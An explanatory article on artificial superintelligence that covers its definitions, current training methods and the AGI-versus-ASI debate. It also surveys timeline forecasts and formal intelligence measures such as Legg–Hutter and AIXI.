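# Artificial superintelligence: whether it can be built, and what stands in the way

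## What superintelligence means, and how today's systems are trained

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, and from narrow superhuman systems, which beat every person in only one field. Nobody has built a superintelligence. Whether anyone can depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on how capable current training methods can make AI.

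### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because this definition compares the machine with a single person, a machine could meet it and still achieve less than a large laboratory. Good expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess about the direction of the field. He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

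In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also compared superintelligence with individual humans, defining it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open what the intellect was made of and whether it was conscious. His definition excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many other things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

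Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and most later writers start from this definition. The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a computer emulation of a brain that runs at 10,000 times the biological rate. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since five hours at that rate equal nearly six years of thinking. But the outside world would not speed up. In Bostrom's example, the emulation would see a dropped teacup take hours to fall to the carpet. A clinical trial would also seem 10,000 times longer.

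Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence, in a passage reproduced in the forum entry *Collective superintelligence*, as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current system. Present-day companies resemble one only weakly. A company can design every part of a smartphone at once because the work divides into human-sized pieces, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. A company with many millions of well-coordinated AI workers might qualify. Adding workers helps little when a task is hard to divide, such as finding one fact on the internet. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side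 by side would finish only a bit sooner than one.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein developed but ten thousand average physicists working together probably could not have. This thought experiment compares humans with another human, so it illustrates a difference in quality but doesn't show how far above people such differences could go. In a passage reproduced in Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that quality would make a difference on problems that have many interdependent parts and whose solutions cannot be checked one step at a time. Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so the distinction between them matters most at the start.

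### Google DeepMind's thresholds

"Greatly exceeds" is vague. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a more definite standard. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do the work perhaps ten times faster or more. With 30,000 experts, that is more than 300,000 person-years of work in about a year.

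The experts in this comparison have only the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. Without some such limit the test would not work, because a large enough group of people could in principle build a superintelligence and use it to match any machine's performance.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading professionals at the board game Go, is not an ASI by this definition. Neither is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Each is superhuman only in its own domain, whereas Genewein and colleagues require superhuman ability across virtually all the tasks and domains that people care about. A system that matched human experts in every domain without exceeding them in any would fall between their two thresholds. But millions of copies of one model working in parallel may count as a single ASI.

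The thresholds rest on a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system. Genewein and colleagues use it to treat intelligence as a continuum, with AGI in one region and ASI well above it. Real systems will improve unevenly across tasks. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first system to match the median person on all tasks will far exceed the median on many of them.

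Other writers define these terms differently, so two forecasts of "AGI" can concern quite different machines. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for systems that outperform collective human expertise. It also acknowledges that people vary too much for there to be one "human level".

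### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) objected to the whole line of definitions that began with Good. He argued that they don't distinguish the capacity to learn from the competence a system already has. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. In humans the two are so closely linked that the difference seldom matters. Drexler's test case is a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The scientist would still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call them intelligent.

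AI developers routinely separate learning from performing. A released version of a model can be fixed software that performs without learning anything. Developers can also pool the experience of many running copies, train a new version on it, and distribute that version as a download. Schools cannot combine and copy what their pupils have learned in this way.

"Could AI become superintelligent?" covers two questions. One is whether a system could have superhuman competence in nearly every field when it is released. The other is whether it could acquire new competence in unfamiliar situations as fast as people do, or faster. Meeting DeepMind's bar plausibly requires some of both, since work on a problem that occupies tens of thousands of experts for ten years will turn up things that nobody knew at the start. A system would have to use those discoveries somehow, though it might do so by keeping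 notes, without any change to the underlying model.

### How developers make a current model

A small invented problem can illustrate the stages of training. How many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5? The answer is 266.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as mostly web pages, books and articles. They divide it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from those before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers,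 to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the collection. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for a family of models and published every stage of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens, including images, for the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

For the counting problem, this material contains textbook chapters and forum answers that use the standard method: start with 999 numbers, remove the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, then correct for the numbers removed more than once. People wrote nearly all of it. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned much of the method but doesn't consistently answer questions. Given the question alone, it may continue with question 2 of an imaginary exercise sheet, because such pages often do. Many developers now add a stage of training on more carefully selected text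 before the next stage. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into something that responds to requests. Developers train it on thousands to millions of examples, each pairing a request with a good response. Here the example would be a full solution:

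999 − 499 − 333 − 199 + 166 + 99 + 66 − 33 = 266

This is still imitation, although the model need not be imitating a person's work. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces that a machine had written. Ettinger and colleagues then applied preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses and shifts it towards the better one in each pair.

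In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. For some tasks the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's rankings of answers. For others it comes from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. RL with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing RLVR because a program could check every task in the training set, which avoided the need for a reward model whose errors might have drowned out the useful signal.

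A verifier for the counting problem only has to compare the model's final number with 266. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and three end in 266 while others end in 299 because they left out the last subtraction. *Mellum2* and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) both describe models trained with versions of group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average here is 0.375. Training makes the right attempts, which are 0.625 above the average, more likely, and the wrong ones, which are 0.375 below it, less likely. The usual version also rescales these differences. If all eight attempts had failed, every difference would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

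This stage doesn't require worked solutions. A person or program supplies the question and the answer, 266, but the model finds its own method of getting from one to the other, which may not appear in any textbook. The verifier checks only the final answer, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward.

DeepSeek's developers run fine-tuning and RL separately for mathematics, coding and other fields to produce a set of specialist models. They then train one general model to match the specialists on responses that the general model itself has produced. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes fine-tuning, then RL, then this merging step as the standard sequence, and reports no new algorithm in it. The developers changed the data, using automated pipelines to create tasks, and environments to attempt them in, on a large scale. In Olmo 3, by contrast, most of the time went to pretraining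 and its extensions, which took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent on the 32-billion-parameter model.

The last step is extra computation while the model answers. The "Think" versions of Olmo 3 write out a long trace of reasoning before giving a final answer, while the "Instruct" versions skip the trace and reply sooner. On the counting problem, a trace might include a second method as a check. The pattern of divisibility repeats every 30 numbers, and 8 numbers in each 30 qualify, so 33 blocks give 264, and 991 and 997 bring the total to 266. Developers can also have a model make many attempts in parallel and select among them. In ordinary use, none of this changes the parameters, so anything new the model works out is missing from the next conversation unless someone saves the result or trains the model on it.

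### Five views on going further

Genewein and colleagues call human-level AGI "a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organizations", and their own report maps possible routes from there to ASI. Keep the Future Human, a critic of the race, likewise describes trillion-dollar companies competing to reach AGI. Whether success at that would lead on to superintelligence is a matter on which five views compete:

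- Nothing stops machine intelligence near the human level, because the limits of human brains are not limits on computers.
- Automated AI research will carry AI past human ability, as each generation of systems helps to produce a better one.
- Superintelligence must learn from its own experience, because imitating what people have written cannot take a system far enough beyond them.
- Only use in the real world supplies the needed feedback, which developers cannot reproduce with artificial tasks and automatic scores.
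- Superintelligence is a confused idea, or would gain little, because intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise indefinitely or because other things limit what it can achieve.

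## How the question differs from the debate about human-level AI

People often argue about AGI and then apply the conclusion to superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, for example, describes "superintelligence or AGI" as a single hypothetical system. But the two differ in whether an example already exists, whether people can show a machine what to do, how anyone would test the result, and how many skills the machine needs. Any of these differences can make an argument that works for one milestone fail for the other.

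### Four differences

Human-level intelligence is physically possible, since every human brain is an example of it. Anyone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive must therefore argue that engineers won't work out how to build it, or that computers cannot do what brains do. General superintelligence has no such example, because no known animal, machine or company far outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The brain doesn't show how much more intelligence physics allows. Chess programs and AlphaFold show that it is physically possible to exceed the best human performance in their fields, but not that one system could do so in nearly all fields at once.

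People can demonstrate human-level work, so developers can collect thousands of competent legal briefs, diagnoses and computer programs for a model to imitate. Training on enough good examples is therefore at least a coherent plan for building AGI. This plan fails for work better than any human's, because nobody can write the examples. Training then needs some other source of improvement, such as trial and error, with a verifier checking the results.

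Some researchers reject training on text alone even as a route to AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long worked on AI at Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it will never produce human-level intelligence. His new company hopes to train AI on video instead. He objects to relying on text, and people can supply other kinds of examples. Superintelligence poses a harder problem, because people can't supply any examples of performance beyond human ability.

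AGI is also easier to test for than superintelligence, because people and machines can do the same work and graders can compare the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. Running such a test would be expensive, but the procedure is clear. Once a system beats everyone, the same test can no longer measure how far ahead it is. Nobody could stage the ten-year contest against tens of thousands of experts that DeepMind's threshold describes.

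Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent if it performs about equally well alone and with a large group of people helping it. Testers could at least try this in a single field. They decided against this definition because it may be much harder to meet, since people who work with AI become more capable too. They also thought it would encourage people to conclude wrongly that they were obsolete, when they would still be needed to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile. The complaint that nobody could recognise superintelligence is therefore overstated, but it is more justified than the same complaint about AGI.

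The last difference is breadth. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun points out that robots still cannot do what any cat can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing this test is good evidence against AGI if the definition includes physical tasks. It is little evidence about whether a machine could outdo every chemist at designing a catalyst, because a system can excel in one field without physical skills, as AlphaFold does at predicting protein structures.

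Other missing skills matter for both milestones. Bouchard's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (2025) reports that Hassabis said AGI still needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning between training runs. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (May 2026), Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. Results in mathematics have made the point about breakthroughs out of date. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. The point about learning from experience still stands, and it is a more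 serious objection to superintelligence than clumsiness in a kitchen, because a scientist who learned nothing from failed experiments would not get far on a ten-year problem.

### Whether one milestone predicts the other

Under some definitions, if AGI is far off, superintelligence is too. If AGI means only a system that matches the typical person at nearly every intellectual task, then a system that far exceeds people at nearly every such task also counts as AGI, so superintelligence cannot come first.

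Many definitions of AGI include conditions that a superintelligence need not meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires that the system cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A machine that outperformed every research institute in the world at ten times their wage bill would fail this condition but could still be a superintelligence. Other definitions require the ability to do physical work, such as wiring a house. Under those definitions, AI may become superhuman at science before it counts as AGI.

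Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a system is better than any human at mathematics and programming, drafts contracts at the 90th percentile, and learns an unfamiliar office job at only the 10th percentile. If AGI has to reach the human median on every task, this system doesn't qualify, because it is below the median at learning jobs. If the next version learns jobs as well as the median person and is otherwise unchanged, it qualifies as AGI and is already superhuman at two of the four tasks.

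The earlier version might have qualified as AGI under a definition that averages scores across tasks, since its skill at mathematics could make up for its slow learning. Neither version would qualify under a definition that requires top-expert performance at everything. By the time a system met that standard, it might be so good at mathematics and programming that little separated AGI from superintelligence. People who agree about everything the machine can do could therefore disagree about which milestone it has reached.

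The opposite inference, that superintelligence will follow because AGI is already here, needs a further premise. Some researchers do think AGI is here. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig and a 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and others, and blame such claims on confusion over definitions. The further premise might be that developers can run millions of fast copies of these systems, use them to design better ones, or keep adding computing power. Each of these is an empirical claim that could be false. If AGI came mostly from imitating people, for example, the method that produced it might stop working at about human level.

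Genewein and colleagues think AI systems are unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least in large groups. They base this on properties such as exact copying and faster processing, rather than on the arrival of AGI. They add that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power may determine how far the systems get.

### Superhuman specialists without AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They instead propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills, and it need not have all of them at once. In Drexler's terms, SAI is therefore more about a system's capacity to learn than about the competence it already has.

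One argument against making human-level AI the goal starts from the claim that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, so seeing and walking feel easy to them, although both are hard for computers. Chess feels hard, but computers mastered it long ago. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only compared with other people, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. On this view, people don't notice how narrow their abilities are because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. If so, calling human-level ability "general" is a mistake, and copying it is an oddly limited ambition.

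The mathematical part of the case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so no single algorithm is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next one. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a program that continues the pattern will be right half the time, and so will a program that always breaks it. An algorithm can do better only by assuming something about the problems it will meet, and that assumption will make it do worse on other problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

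In December 2025, Hassabis replied on the social network X to an earlier version of this argument. According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. By "general" he meant that, given enough time, memory and data, the system's architecture could learn anything computable. He thought brains and current AI models both come close to this. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people, who evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems when time and memory are realistically limited.

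That answer is correct, but it hardly affects AGI or superintelligence as most people use the terms. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of those have no pattern to find. The problems people care about come from one physical world with many shared regularities, and a learner that exploits those regularities can outperform others across all of these problems. The Legg–Hutter score behind DeepMind's thresholds gives simpler tasks more weight, so algorithms no longer all score the same. Genewein and colleagues note that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI similarly, counting tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a word they leave undefined.

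Their practical argument for specialisation is better. They say that, with equal resources, a system that only predicts protein structures will probably do it better than one that also folds laundry. AlphaFold owed its success to training and design choices aimed at one scientific problem, and training a model on one task can make it worse at another. But they accept that related tasks can also help each other, and that a broad system could match the specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. DeepSeek's merging step already turns separate specialists into one general model. A collection of superhuman specialists covering nearly every field would be hard to distinguish from a superintelligence, so the disagreement is mainly about how to build one.

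LeCun's case against today's language models is a separate matter. These models produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of containing a fatal error, and the errors are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one fatal error per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that long tasks make such models unreliable. But the calculation assumes that models never correct their mistakes, and current systems constantly correct theirs. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which would be close to impossible if every mistake were fatal.

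### Forecasts for each milestone

A forecast of AGI is useful only with a clear definition of the term. Two founders of DeepMind have given different timelines, which could both be right because they refer to different levels of capability. According to The Decoder, Shane Legg said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI", which could handle many human cognitive tasks, might arrive as early as 2028. A month later, Fortune reported that Demis Hassabis expected genuine human-level AGI in five to ten years.

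The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned the name by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists under its 90th-percentile definition, and when this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the panel's first survey in 2025.

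The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily omit. Without that assumption, combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If AGI does arrive this century, their median estimates give a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The wording of the milestone is also unsettled. A footnote in the institute's own post describes it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is well above the 90th percentile. Both versions are much more demanding than matching a typical person, and neither provides a date for superintelligence.

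*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relies on a survey from October 2023 for the views of AI researchers. In that survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. People often quote this as a date for AGI, but a machine that beats human workers at every task would also come close to meeting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

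Such dates are unstable. In the same survey, another 774 participants were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should be close together, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The form of the question also mattered. People asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead. In its analysis, researchers gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

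Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that AI would be "vastly better than humans across all professions" two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Most researchers therefore expected the step from one to the other to take more than two years, but probably less than thirty.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a shorter gap. The user casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked them to estimate the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. In October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters. Earlier, when 283 forecasters had answered, it was 42.2 months, with a quarter of the probability below about 12 months and a quarter above 142. Forecasters gave about 2% to a gap of less than a day and 11% to one of more than fifty years. "Weak" AGI is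 a much lower starting point than high-level machine intelligence, so one would expect a longer gap. The difference probably has more to do with who answered, and when, than with any agreed estimate of the distance.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for a specialist AI system and a general one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the specialist as a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. All the forecasters expected this system to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main reason was that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate,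 mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to an earlier date that month and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The dates for general systems are roughly twenty years earlier than the panel's, even though those systems must meet a higher standard. This is partly because the panel answered in the spring, before METR published its estimate. Recent forecasting records also give some support to earlier dates. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours on METR's test before the survey closed.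 Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the institute had already found that both groups underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted the slowest progress, AI experts had predicted somewhat too little, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. When those leaders said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to eighteen months. The underestimates are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they cannot be used to calculate by how much, because they concerned benchmarks a year or two ahead. The panel's question covers every non-physical occupation, includes a limit on cost,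 and requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived.

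## The view that nothing stops machine intelligence near the human level

People who hold this view think intelligence far above ours is physically possible, and that machines are better placed than brains to reach it. The view doesn't require knowing how or when anyone will build such a machine. Its supporters argue mainly that human brains stopped improving for reasons that don't apply to computers, so it would be a strange coincidence if computers stopped at the same point.

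The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that nothing stops machine intelligence near the human level. Human brain size was limited because a much wider birth canal would have made it hard to walk upright, but developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also argues that when people automate a task, computers usually end up far better at it than people. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, surpassed every human player after three days of training.

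Go was an unusually favourable case, though. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself as often as its developers liked, and the rules always determined who had won, whereas few other fields offer as much practice or as clear a test of success.

Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence rests partly on a comparison with animals. Sotala (2017) recounts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that other animals cannot acquire human abilities even when people train them intensively. Other possible minds may likewise be able to learn things that we cannot.

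### What human expertise suggests

Sotala used research on human experts to judge how far intelligence could exceed the human level. On this account, experts mostly recognise a situation and know what to expect from it. In unfamiliar situations they have to simulate what might happen, usually with only about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor's main error was assuming that the government would close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. A computer simulation can include thousands of variables, and its users can add a missing one and run it again.

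Considering extra variables could be useful, because results from the tournament that produced the superforecasters suggest that small gains in foresight don't require exponentially more of them. The tournament used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and random guessing earns 0.5. After a year the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many different questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala concludes that modest improvements in reasoning can make predictions much better.

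Higher ability also continues to bring greater achievement at the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 Americans in roughly the top 1% for ability. In the top quarter of this group, 7.5% had earned patents, against 3.8% in the bottom quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, the figure was 19%. 3% of the top quarter had tenure at a leading US university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter, a larger relative gap. The patent figures are better evidence that ability still mattered, because tenured posts are limited and a slight advantage can decide who gets one.

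Sotala sees no obvious reason why the benefits of intelligence should run out at exactly the level that human biology allows. Human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal, their energy supply, the speed of nerve signals and the space taken up by wiring. The returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, though, and some kinds of prediction are hard for everyone. Forecasts of political events approach chance three to five years ahead. Stockbrokers and court judges gain little skill from experience because they seldom get clear feedback on their decisions, and a machine in their place would have the same problem. But predictability also depends on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

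### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that computers have over brains. They argue that all six increase with computing power, so the gap between machines and people should widen as hardware improves. More computing power makes moving and copying more useful but does not change the ability itself.

| Advantage | What it allows | Does it grow with computing power? |
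|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Yes, but laboratory equipment and robots don't speed up to match |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or following many lines of thought at once | Yes, possibly with diminishing returns |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind, and memorising large parts of the internet | Yes |
| Moving between machines | Switching to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | Indirectly: better computers make moving more worthwhile |
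| Exact copying | Saving, pausing and duplicating a system along with everything it has learned | The possible number of copies grows |
| Sharing experience | Combining what many copies have learned, including the adjustments to their parameters | Yes: more copies gather more experience and can share it faster |

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but this doesn't mean a machine thinks that much faster, because a model needs a huge number of switching operations to produce one word. MIRI also accepts that computers currently use energy far less efficiently than brains. Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind. People's working memory may depend on how well they pick out relevant information,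 which is more a matter of software than hardware.

A system cannot always learn to make good decisions from another agent's shared experience, because a recording of the agent's decisions may leave out what caused them. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has benefited people. We have to form compact models of the world and of each other because we can exchange so little information. A machine with fast connections might never need to form such models. AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of our concepts, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

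### The Legg–Hutter measure

Speed, memory and copying let a machine do more thinking. A theory by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also co-wrote the DeepMind report, addresses how good the machine's decisions could be. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1 so that no single environment dominates the result.

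An agent's intelligence is then its expected reward in every computable environment, weighted and added together. In slightly simplified notation, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write this as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

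Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Expecting 10 seems more intelligent, so the measure gives higher scores to agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

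Suppose that only three environments exist:

- **Buttons.** The agent presses one of two buttons, ten times in all. The left one pays 0.1 per press and the right one pays nothing. The shortest program is 2 bits long, so the weight is 1/4.
- **Coins.** The agent makes one guess about two fair coins and receives 1 if it is right. The program has 3 bits, so the weight is 1/8.
- **Strategy game.** The agent receives 1 for a win. The program has 5 bits, so the weight is 1/32.

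A generalist tries the right button once and then switches to the left, which earns 0.9. It guesses one head, which is correct half the time, and wins the strategy game 20% of the time. A specialist always wins the strategy game, but it presses the right button every time and guesses two heads, which is correct a quarter of the time. Their scores are:

Generalist: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.5) + (1/32 × 0.2) ≈ 0.294

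Specialist: (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0.25) + (1/32 × 1) ≈ 0.063

This matches the intuition behind the measure. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

However, the result depends on the language the programs are written in. If another language described the strategy game in 2 bits and the buttons in 5, the specialist would score about 0.281 and the generalist about 0.141, although neither had changed its behaviour. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of language brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective" for this reason. The languages in their proofs are contrived, but there is no agreed way to exclude them.

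Genewein and colleagues need only the idea of a continuum, which this objection does not refute. It is also very plausible that people are far from the top on any reasonable list of tasks, since they forget, tire and make mistakes in arithmetic. But the formula alone cannot establish this, because the conclusion depends on what we know about people and on the choice of tasks.

### What AIXI proves

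The agent that maximises the Legg–Hutter score is called AIXI. It begins with every program that might be producing its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that don't fit what has happened so far. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the programs that remain.

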